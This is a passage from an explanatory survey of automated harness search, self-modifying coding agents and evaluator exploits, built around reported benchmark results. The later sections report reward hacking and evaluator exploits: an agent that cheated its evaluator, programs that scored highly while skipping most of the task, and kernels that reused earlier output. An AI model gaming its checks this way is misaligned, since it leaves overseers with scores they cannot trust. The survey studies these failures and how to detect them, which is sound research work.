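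This overstates the problem, because the 90 answers are three answers each to the same 30 questions. If the model always solved nine of the questions and never solved the others, it would score exactly 30% every time. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that majority voting on the 2025 problems needs about 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good harnesses would gain about 5 points from luck. Majority voting, which involves no search, also dropped about 5 points, presumably because the 2025 problems are harder. Together, luck and harder problems would produce a drop of about 10 points, close to what the team observed. The match is rough, since other harnesses may be noisier than majority voting and real harnesses differ in quality.

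Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing in stages, scoring every harness with a few repetitions and then retesting only the best 20% with more. For 50 harnesses, this takes 50 × 90 answers and then 10 × 300, or 7,500 in total, compared with 15,000 if every harness gets 300. On the noise estimate above, the luckiest of ten equal harnesses would then gain only about 2 points from luck. The retest has to use fresh answers, because the old ones include the luck that got the harness selected. Detecting a harness that just happens to suit these 30 questions requires new questions.

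The team also replaced the average score with the *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a harness beats one run of each of its rivals. This avoids choosing a harness whose average depends on rare, very good runs. With both changes, independent sampling found a harness that beat the other search-designed ones on the 2025 problems but only matched a majority vote of ten, a very simple harness. Without them, ten retests had shown no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, so the evaluation mattered more than the search method.

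### A coding agent that reads the full history

It is hard to tell from a single score why a harness failed. An agent may fail at its fortieth step because the harness dropped a note at the fifth. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, improve harnesses and let it read the full record of earlier attempts. Each harness has a folder with its code, scores and execution traces, which record every prompt, tool call and reply. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of these records, far more than the model can read at once, so the agent searches the files with ordinary commands and chooses which to open. There is no rule for choosing parents. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

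| Test | Meta-Harness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 48.6% | 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | 73.1% | 70.2% for ACE |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.8% | 34.1% without retrieval, 38.1% with the best standard retrieval |
| TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, 81.8% for ForgeCode |
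| TerminalBench-2 with Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% | 35.5% for Goose |

In the classification task, GPT-OSS-120B receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new cases, for instance by predicting the criminal charge from a description of a legal case. The winning harness lists all possible labels, shows the most relevant example of each, and adds pairs of similar examples with different labels. It needs one call and less than a quarter of the context that ACE uses. Most of the gain came from the legal dataset, where it scored 45% against ACE's 29%. On a chemistry dataset it scored slightly below ACE.

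Lee and colleagues also gave other search methods the same coding agent and the same number of evaluations. On the questions used for the search, the best Meta-Harness design reached 56.7%, against 45.6% for TTT-Discover, 44.2% for independent sampling and 43.3% for OpenEvolve. This comparison leaves out the cost of reading the records, but evaluation was the main expense. The traces seem to explain the lead. When the agent saw only code and scores, its best design reached 41.3%, and when it also saw written summaries of the runs, 38.7%. The summaries apparently left out details the agent needed to diagnose failures.

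For mathematics, the harness could retrieve worked solutions from a collection of over 500,000 problems. The search, run with GPT-OSS-20B, produced a program that sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and looks up examples differently for each. The program improved the results of all five models tested, four of which had played no part in the search. But most of the 4.7-point gain comes from retrieval itself, since ordinary keyword search gives 3.4 points and standard retrieval with embeddings gives 4.0.

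TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The log of one run shows how the agent designing the harness used the records. Its first two designs each fixed a different suspected bug and also changed the prompt, and both scored about 6 points below the starting harness. The agent noticed that both designs used the new prompt, whose instructions to clean up had led the model to delete files it still needed. The third design kept the bug fixes without the new prompt and scored 1.1 points below the starting harness. After three more failures, the agent stopped changing the control flow. Its seventh design, the best of the run, ran one command before the first model call to list the files, programming languages and other tools available, and added the result to the prompt. This saves the model two to four steps of exploration.

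The reasoning in the log is sensible, but the benchmark result is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, because splitting such a small benchmark would have left too little to guide the search. The 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA equals about one and a half tasks, and could come from choosing the luckiest of several designs. Lee and colleagues checked the code for answers to specific tasks, which would catch deliberate overfitting but not luck. The nine new classification datasets are better evidence that a discovered harness can work beyond the tasks used to find it.

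### Moving a harness to another model

Three papers from the second half of 2026 moved finished harnesses to other models without further search. *Harness^2* (2026) used WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers coding and office work. *MemoHarness* (2026) used Terminal-Bench, and *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used SEC-bench, which tests software security.

| Harness built for | Model that runs it | Benchmark | Change in points |
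|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | WorkBuddy-Bench, coding | +17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | WorkBuddy-Bench, coding | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | WorkBuddy-Bench, coding | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench | +23.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-4.1 | Terminal-Bench | +3.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | SEC-bench | +24.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | SEC-bench | −12.2 |

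Most transfers help, but the size of the gain is hard to predict, and one model did much worse. The Terminal-Bench results apparently come from only 18 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 5 or 6 points.

A harness built for the model that runs it usually does better still. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from its own harness, compared with 24.5 from the borrowed one. *ExpHarness* (2026) found that harnesses moved from large models to small ones did worse than harnesses trained for the small ones. The fit matters even more when the model has been fine-tuned for a particular harness. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the final harness and its matching model scored 77.2% on a tool-use benchmark. The same harness with earlier versions of the model averaged 71.9%, and the final model with earlier harnesses averaged 71.1%, not far above the original pair's 69.3%. The models had at most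 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may adapt to an unfamiliar harness more easily.

Stronger models often gain less from a harness. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested several models on tasks with very long inputs, with and without a harness. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5% with its best harness, while GPT-5.6-sol rose from 60% to 68%. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) suggests, based on coding tasks, that evolved harnesses help by supplying working habits the model lacks. Its searches for better harnesses brought no gain for Python or for GPT-5-mini, presumably because the model already had these habits. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with the best automatically built harness beat the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks tested.

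The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the models whose Terminal-Bench scores appear above, yet it gained the least. GPT-5.6-sol's modest average hides large changes in both directions. On finding the odd memo out in a collection, one harness raised its score from 44% to 100%, while another lowered it to 10%. A better model needs fewer reminders to check its work, but it still can't read everything at once and still needs information about which programs a computer has installed. Harness changes that provide information or access should therefore stay useful longer than those that compensate for bad habits.

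A harness can also save money even when it doesn't raise the score. *HarnessBridge* (2026) trained a small controller that filters what passes between the model and its environment. With this controller, GPT-5.4-Nano's score rose from 15.7% to 22.5%. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 53.9%, but the model used about 89% fewer tokens.

### When the search pays for itself

One run of Meta Agent Search cost Hu and colleagues $300 to $500, mostly for evaluating the harnesses. El and colleagues asked how many questions a designed harness must answer before it becomes cheaper per correct answer than a hand-designed one. If the search costs D, the new harness costs c per question and has accuracy a, and the old one costs c₀ and has accuracy a₀, the two are equal after

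n = D / (a·c₀/a₀ − c)

questions. Suppose the search costs $300 and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, while the cost per question rises from 10 to 11 cents. The search then pays for itself after 30,000 questions. If the new harness costs 12 cents or more per question, it never does.

In the experiments, the harnesses designed by the meta agent cost more to run than the hand-designed ones. The search paid for itself on reading comprehension and general knowledge after about 15,000 questions, but only when the meta agent ignored its earlier designs, and it never paid for itself on mathematics and science. This calculation treats two cheap correct answers as better than one expensive one, which makes sense if someone can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones. If a wrong answer does real damage, a more accurate harness can be worth a much higher cost.

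The models in that study are old, and a search can now take less work. *Reinforcement Building* requires a few hundred training episodes per harness and recommends building a new harness for each model. Developers then have to repeat the training whenever they change models, so a harness has to provide enough benefit to justify that work before the next model replaces the current one.

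## Agents that rewrite their own code

The harness searches by Hu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues never change the designer. An agent that edits its own harness is its own designer, so an edit that makes it better at editing should also improve its later edits. It is hard to measure whether this happens, and most experiments measure something easier, such as how many programming tasks the edited agent solves.

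### From proofs to tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal self-improving program, the *Gödel machine*. While it does its ordinary work, it searches for a mathematical proof that some change to its own code would raise its expected utility, meaning the reward it can expect from then on. It makes the change only once it has a proof. The proof searcher is part of that code, so the machine can rewrite it too. *Goedel Machines* proves that such rewrites are globally optimal. Roughly, the machine has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing unchanged, which includes searching for an even better rewrite. The theorem is subject to the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, so the machine may miss a useful change because it can't prove the change is useful.

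Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one project may confuse the agent in another. Current systems therefore make the change and score the new agent on a benchmark. This is much easier than a proof, but it establishes less. The benchmark covers only a sample of tasks, and its scores are noisy. It also measures only how well the agent works now, while the Gödel machine's proof covers everything that follows from the change, including later rewrites.

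Long before language models, some self-modifying programs relied on experience instead of proof to decide which changes to keep. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the *success-story algorithm*, which undoes self-modifications that have not led to a higher long-term rate of reward. These early systems had to search through low-level instructions or network weights, where useful changes are rare.

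The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early self-rewriting system that used a language model. Its central program, the *improver*, prompts the model for better versions of other programs. The system also runs the improver on its own code and scores each new improver by the quality of the solutions it then produces, which directly measures skill at improving programs. Many later systems instead score the agent on programming tasks, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself.

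### One step of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues takes this shortcut. It starts with a single coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness with two tools. One runs commands, and the other shows a file or overwrites all of it.

Each step begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The probability of choosing agent i is proportional to

σ(10(αᵢ − 0.5)) / (1 + nᵢ),

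where αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves, nᵢ is its number of working children, and σ is the sigmoid function. This is nearly the same as ShinkaEvolve's weighted rule. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.100, while one that solves 40% and has one child gets 0.134. The search therefore picks the weaker agent more often. Even an agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047.

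A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then decides what to change. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It picks one general improvement and describes it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file for a new feature. The parent receives the issue as an ordinary coding task on its own code. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could leak the answer to a particular task into the new agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no such answers, although an agent in a separate experiment did cheat its evaluator.

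The new agent first attempts ten benchmark tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score. The search discards the others because they could not make further changes.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Its most useful inventions were a tool that shows selected lines of a file and replaces specified text, and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. Later attempts also took earlier ones into account. These are all familiar features of coding agents designed by people.

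A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the search probably picked an agent whose score was partly luck or that suited those particular tasks.

The language model stayed frozen, so all the gains came from the harness. These gains transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, but the agent from the Polyglot run scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6%. The Polyglot run had tested its agents with o3-mini, and many of its changes may only have made up for that model's weaknesses.

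The absolute scores are now outdated. In an August 2026 experiment, an unmodified starting agent with an open-weight model solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved after two weeks of self-modification.

### Task skill, improvement skill and acceleration

A rising score can support three different claims. The agent may have become better at its tasks (*task skill*), it may have become better at improving agents, including itself (*improvement skill*), or each round of changes may bring more progress than the last with the same resources (*acceleration*). One can happen without the others. An agent that answers every question five times and picks the most common answer has more task skill but is no better at editing code. An agent that does get better at editing code may still not accelerate progress, because the easy improvements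 run out.

The rise from 20% to 50% shows that the agents got better at their tasks. To test whether the agents also got better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent made every edit, however good the agents in the archive became. They also tested two other rules for choosing parents.

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
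|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

When the starting agent made every edit, fewer of the new agents worked, and the best one scored 10 or 11 points lower than in the full system. This is evidence that the agents became better at improving agents, but the comparison matched the number of steps, not the cost. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run with the starting agent as editor cost about $10,000, probably because more of its new agents failed the first ten tasks and were not tested further. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats for the other versions. A cleaner test would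 have the starting agent and the best agent edit the same set of parents, and then compare the children.

The archive seems to matter more here than in circle packing, where a greedy search did about as well. A bad edit to a packing only produces a bad packing, but an agent that edits itself badly can also become worse at making the next edit.

### When the weaker agent is the better parent

Two of the edits that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench, at steps 4 and 56, lowered the score. A search that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line of agents.

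Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, study this problem systematically. They use the term *metaproductivity* for an agent's capacity to lead to good agents later on. To measure it, they borrow the biological idea of a *clade*, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The metaproductivity of agent a's clade is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a],

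where U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. In words, it is the score one can expect from the best agent in the clade by the end of the search. Nobody knows this number while the search is running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimate = tests passed in the clade / tests run in the clade.

Suppose agent A attempts each task three times and takes a vote, which helps it solve tasks but does little to improve its edits. Agent B makes only one attempt, but it rarely breaks code when it edits because it has a tool that replaces single lines. Each has two children, and every agent has run 20 tests.

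| | Agent's own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 40 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 23 of 40 | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Agent B is the better parent even though agent A has the better score. The search chooses between them by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta(1 + passed, 1 + failed) distribution and edits the agent with the highest number. Each distribution lies around the agent's pass rate and narrows as results accumulate. B gets the higher number about three times in four when the counts include the whole clade's results, but A would get it about three times in four if they included only the agents' own results. The system also narrows the distributions as its budget runs out, so it explores less towards the end.

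Pooling gives the search more data about each lineage, so it can run fewer tests on each agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests per agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs at least 60 tests on every agent that can still edit code.

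Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also prove that a search with access to the true value of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs takes no resources. The last assumption sets aside the difficulty of finding proofs, which is what makes a real Gödel machine impractical. The theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

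Wang and colleagues tested how well the clade estimate predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the part of the clade that contained that score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41, so the advantage on SWE-bench depends partly on the weighting. On Polyglot, the clade estimate was clearly better with or without it.

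### Equal numbers of tests

Wang and colleagues then gave three systems 800 tests each. The third, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always builds on its best agent so far. Maxime Robeyns and colleagues presented it in 2025, and in its original run its score on a random subset of SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (start: 40.0%) | CPU hours | Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | CPU hours |
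|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

Neighbouring systems in the table differ by only two SWE-bench tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence that one is better than the next. The time savings are much larger, but they come partly from running edits and tests in parallel.

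The Self-Improving Coding Agent stopped making progress on SWE-bench after 360 tests. Its prompts had grown too long for the model, and it kept running into the same error. The plateau at 50.0% therefore came from a fault in the harness and does not show a limit to self-editing. On Polyglot it finished all 800 tests and had the smallest gain of the three.

A longer run provides better evidence of task skill. With 8,000 tests on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks the search had not used, taken from another version of the benchmark, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, scored 39.6% with the same model.

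None of this isolates an agent's skill at improving itself. Descendants inherit an agent's code as well as its way of editing, so a clade can do well simply because its ancestor's code was a good starting point.

### Better evidence for each edit

A search can also help the editor make better changes. In most self-modifying systems, each edit responds to one failed task, and that failure may be an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. In the first, the editor sees the same agent's attempts at two tasks. If the agent skipped the tests in both a Java task and a Rust task, the flaw is probably general. In the second, the editor sees two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one succeeded, the difference suggests what the other lacks, and the failing agent adapts the idea to its own code. Both comparisons reuse records from the archive, so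 they need no additional tests.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparing failures helps. In the model, a task succeeds only if several parts of the harness all work. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to one in two. But if the failures have different causes, the two shared parts may both be fine, and the editor would be looking in the wrong place.

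In August 2026, Liu and colleagues compared this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 tests and 24 edits. On the SWE-bench subset, this system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks. On Polyglot, this system's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, a difference of about nine tasks. The agent from this system's Polyglot run also did better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the search never used. It scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent.

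The ablations suggest that results vary a lot between runs. Without comparisons between agents, the Polyglot score was 74.6%, lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though that system uses neither kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat these experiments. The results concern task skill, since no test separates the evolved agents' ability to edit from the effect of the better evidence they receive.

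### Scoring an edit before running it

Even a well-informed editor produces many useless changes, and testing them all takes most of the budget. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict which edits will help. At each step the model proposes eight edits, a linear formula scores them, and only the highest-scoring one goes to the benchmark. The formula combines the parent's score with eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit, which the software gets by converting the edit into an embedding and compressing it with a random projection.

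Each run first tests 96 edits to fit the formula, then uses it for 24 steps. The October 2026 comparison with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule gave both methods the same number of tests and repeated every run twelve times. The table shows average scores on tasks that neither method used for selection. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Method | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot |
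|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Formula with the parent's score only | 84.2% | 23.0% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 85.1% | 25.7% | 86.5% | 64.0% |
| Formula with the parent's score and the edit | 87.0% | 28.4% | 86.6% | 65.2% |

The full formula came first in all four columns, but its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection was only 0.1 to 2.7 points. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for the lead includes zero (−0.9 to 4.7 points). The formula's predicted scores also correlated only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34.

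The method did surprisingly well, given that it spent more than 80% of its tests on fitting the formula. It still matched a search that spent nearly all of its tests on new agents. If one formula worked for many runs, the method could need far fewer tests, but Darzi and colleagues fitted a new one for each run. The experiment tests whether choosing better edits leads to greater task skill, not whether the resulting agents propose better edits.

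### Making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's shortcut works only if the benchmark resembles self-modification. Skill at fixing software plausibly helps an agent fix its own software, but skill at marking essays or playing a game does not. *Hyperagents* (March 2026) describes a way to remove this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of that program, it can also rewrite its own instructions for making changes. A hyperagent that marks essays could therefore improve how it edits itself, even if marking essays doesn't make it better at editing.

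The design keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its tests on tasks. Because the benchmark scores the task agent, an edit that improves only the meta agent leaves the current score unchanged and gives an advantage only later, when its descendants score well. This makes it harder to choose parents. A higher score for the final hyperagent doesn't establish that its meta agent improved, since the task agent alone may have become better. To test the meta agent's skill at making improvements, one could give the evolved and original meta agents the same unfamiliar task and the original task agent, then compare their progress.

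*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses a more restricted design with three layers. The bottom layer is the harness that does the task, the middle layer rewrites the harness, and the top layer rewrites the middle layer's strategy. The system can't change the code that runs the top layer, the test scores, or the division of tasks, so it can't change the standard by which it judges itself. All three layers use the same frozen DeepSeek model.

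Zhou tested the system on text-based games. Between the first harness and the final one, progress rose by 15 percentage points in MiniHack, 25 in TextWorld, 33 in Crafter and 39 in BabyAI. It did not improve in NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Some of the gain may come from doing the reasoning in advance and storing the result as code, because the model could reason at length while it rewrote the harness but not while it played. The system got better at the games, but these figures don't measure how much it gained from rewriting its own strategy.

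### AIDE² and the ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI (2026) chose a task closer to the goal of improving agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, they applied their system AIDE² to an agent that does AI research. This agent repeatedly edits code to raise a measured score, for example by training a better model, designing a better heuristic or improving another agent's harness. AIDE² runs the agent on such tasks with a fixed dollar budget that covers model calls and running the code. It then grades the results on hidden data and accepts a rewritten agent only if its average grade beats the best so far.

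In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat this human-designed agent on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its best solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent chooses among five broad strategies with a bandit rule like ShinkaEvolve's, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also summarises its history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments. This fixes the kind of problem that stopped the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Another new rule was meant to avoid solutions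 with lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues checked the finished runs and found that it had never changed a choice.

In a separate test with 38 cases, agents wrote fast code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the speedups carried over to real training programs. Reward hacking, meaning a better measured score without the intended benefit, fell from 55% of cases for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the grade did not directly reward this reduction.

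In the main run, the human-designed agent made all 99 rewrites, despite the paper's title; no edited agent made the next edit. The human-designed agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it edited ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore shows that the agents became better at their task, although that task is itself a form of improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues separately tested how well an agent improves agents, in what they call the *ignition test*. They had the agent that AIDE² had accepted at step 47 do the rewriting, and compared it with the human-designed agent doing the same job. Both started from the same agent and did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Runs with the discovered agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent,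 but three runs per agent are too few to establish a difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Even a clear win would have shown only that the discovered agent was better at making improvements than the human-designed one. Testing whether the rewrites had made it better at this would also have required runs in which the original agent made the improvements.

Acceleration is harder still to demonstrate. An experiment would have to promote each better agent to editor and measure whether the next round brought more progress for the same money. The main AIDE² run accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, five in the first half and two in the second. Such a slowdown is expected with a fixed editor, as the easy improvements run out. The ignition test promoted an agent only once, so it could not show whether repeated promotions would reverse the slowdown.

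## Programs that exploit their evaluator

AlphaEvolve, AIDE² and the other systems keep the programs that their evaluator scores highly, which works only if a high score means the program does its task well. An *evaluator exploit* is a program that scores well without doing the task the evaluator was meant to measure. Suppose an evaluator for sorting routines checks only that the returned list is in order. A routine that always returns an empty list passes, and it runs faster than any routine that really sorts.

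A high score can also mislead in more ordinary ways. A routine may be *overfitted*, for example tuned to lists of 1,000 numbers because every test list has that length. It may also score well by luck, if the computer was less busy during its test. But a score that looks suspicious can be real. If the inputs are guaranteed to be whole numbers from 0 to 255, a routine can sort them very fast by counting how often each value occurs instead of comparing numbers, which is odd but legitimate.

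| Routine | Second run | Lists of other lengths | Check for missing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list (exploit) | Still fast | Still fast | Fails |
| Tuned to one length (overfitting) | Still fast | Slower | Passes |
| Tested on an idle computer (luck) | Slower | Slower | Passes |
| Counts the values (legitimate surprise) | Still fast | Still fast | Passes |

Repeated runs expose luck and new test cases expose overfitting, but neither exposes the exploit here, because the fault is in the evaluator.

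*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes Ĵ for the measured score and J for the true performance. A step at which Ĵ rises while J falls is a clear warning sign of an exploit. Checking for this sign requires an independent measure of J, which most searches lack. An exploit can also occur without the sign, either because it was present from the start or because it raises Ĵ and leaves J unchanged.

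*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* showed agents one set of tests and scored their programs on a second, held-out set. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without improving the held-out one. On ALE-Bench the figure was 46.8%. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include overfitting as well as exploits, so they don't measure how common exploits are, but they show that the visible score becomes less trustworthy as searches get longer.

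### How selection multiplies an exploit

Even a rare exploit is likely to turn up in a large search. If one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit, a run of 200 proposals has an 18% chance of including at least one, and 40 such runs will almost certainly include one. Independent sampling has the same problem, since it also keeps the highest-scoring proposal.

Evolution makes an exploit more damaging because the program that uses it becomes a parent, and its children usually inherit the flaw. In an archive of 100 programs, ShinkaEvolve's power-law rule with α = 1 makes the top program the parent of 19% of new edits. Once an exploiting program and its copies fill the top ten places, they are the parents of 56%, and programs without the exploit get fewer chances to improve. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit can make the rest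 of a search practically meaningless in this way.

The language model can produce such an exploit unintentionally. It may write a bug that skips part of the work, and selection then keeps the bug because it raised the score.

### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token cost and audited the winning programs. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best program from AdaEvolve scored about five times as high as the best independent sample, but its schedule contained only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer did not check that the schedule included all of them.

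In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. The exploit won only 3 of the 120 runs on this task, but it determined the headline result because the comparison used the best program from many runs. After the audit, AdaEvolve's advantage over sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02, which erased its lead over OpenEvolve and EvoX. OpenEvolve's advantage fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

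The team audited each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score would beat the best score that had already passed the check. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. But a late audit can't recover the proposals that a run used to refine an exploit. The team had to drop three runs in which the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive.

Re-running programs did not expose a fault in Cloudcast, the task of sending data to several places over a network at the lowest cost. The simulator took the prices of the network links from the data that the program submitted, not from the real network, so a plan could deliver everything at a reported cost far below the true one. The team found the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. It affected two of the 113 winners they could re-run, including the best program from EvoX. Removing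 that program lowered EvoX's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05.

In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the scheduling task for language-model requests, the best program served only some of the requests, in the worst case 2%. The logs already recorded the success rate, so the team could exclude these programs without running anything. When the team repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs they checked exploited the evaluator. Finding no exploits in runs with one model is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

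### Circle packings that overlap slightly

Circle packing is a borderline case for the definition. Many evaluators accept circles that overlap by a tiny amount, which allows every radius to be slightly larger. A program that uses this allowance produces a packing that breaks the rules of the mathematical problem, but it clearly has not skipped the task.

A sensible test is to shrink the circles until none overlap and check whether the claimed result still holds. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve still holds, because the correction is hundreds of times smaller than the lead. But with a tolerance of 0.01, a program could gain up to 0.13 from overlaps alone, and a "record" obtained that way would be an exploit. A packing may therefore be a good solution to nine decimal places without being evidence of a record that depends on the tenth.

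Beck and colleagues checked their circle packing with no tolerance and found that two rival results published online failed the same check. After they shrank the circles in both, one rival scored lower than their own packing and the other scored higher, by 0.0000000000000014. That is about three times the smallest difference that standard computer arithmetic can represent between numbers of this size. Beck and colleagues note that at such precision, even the order of the calculations can decide whether a packing counts as valid. Exact arithmetic could settle the ranking, although a difference this small has no practical importance.

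### Sakana AI's corrected speed claims

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write *kernels*, the small programs that perform single operations on a GPU. The company claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

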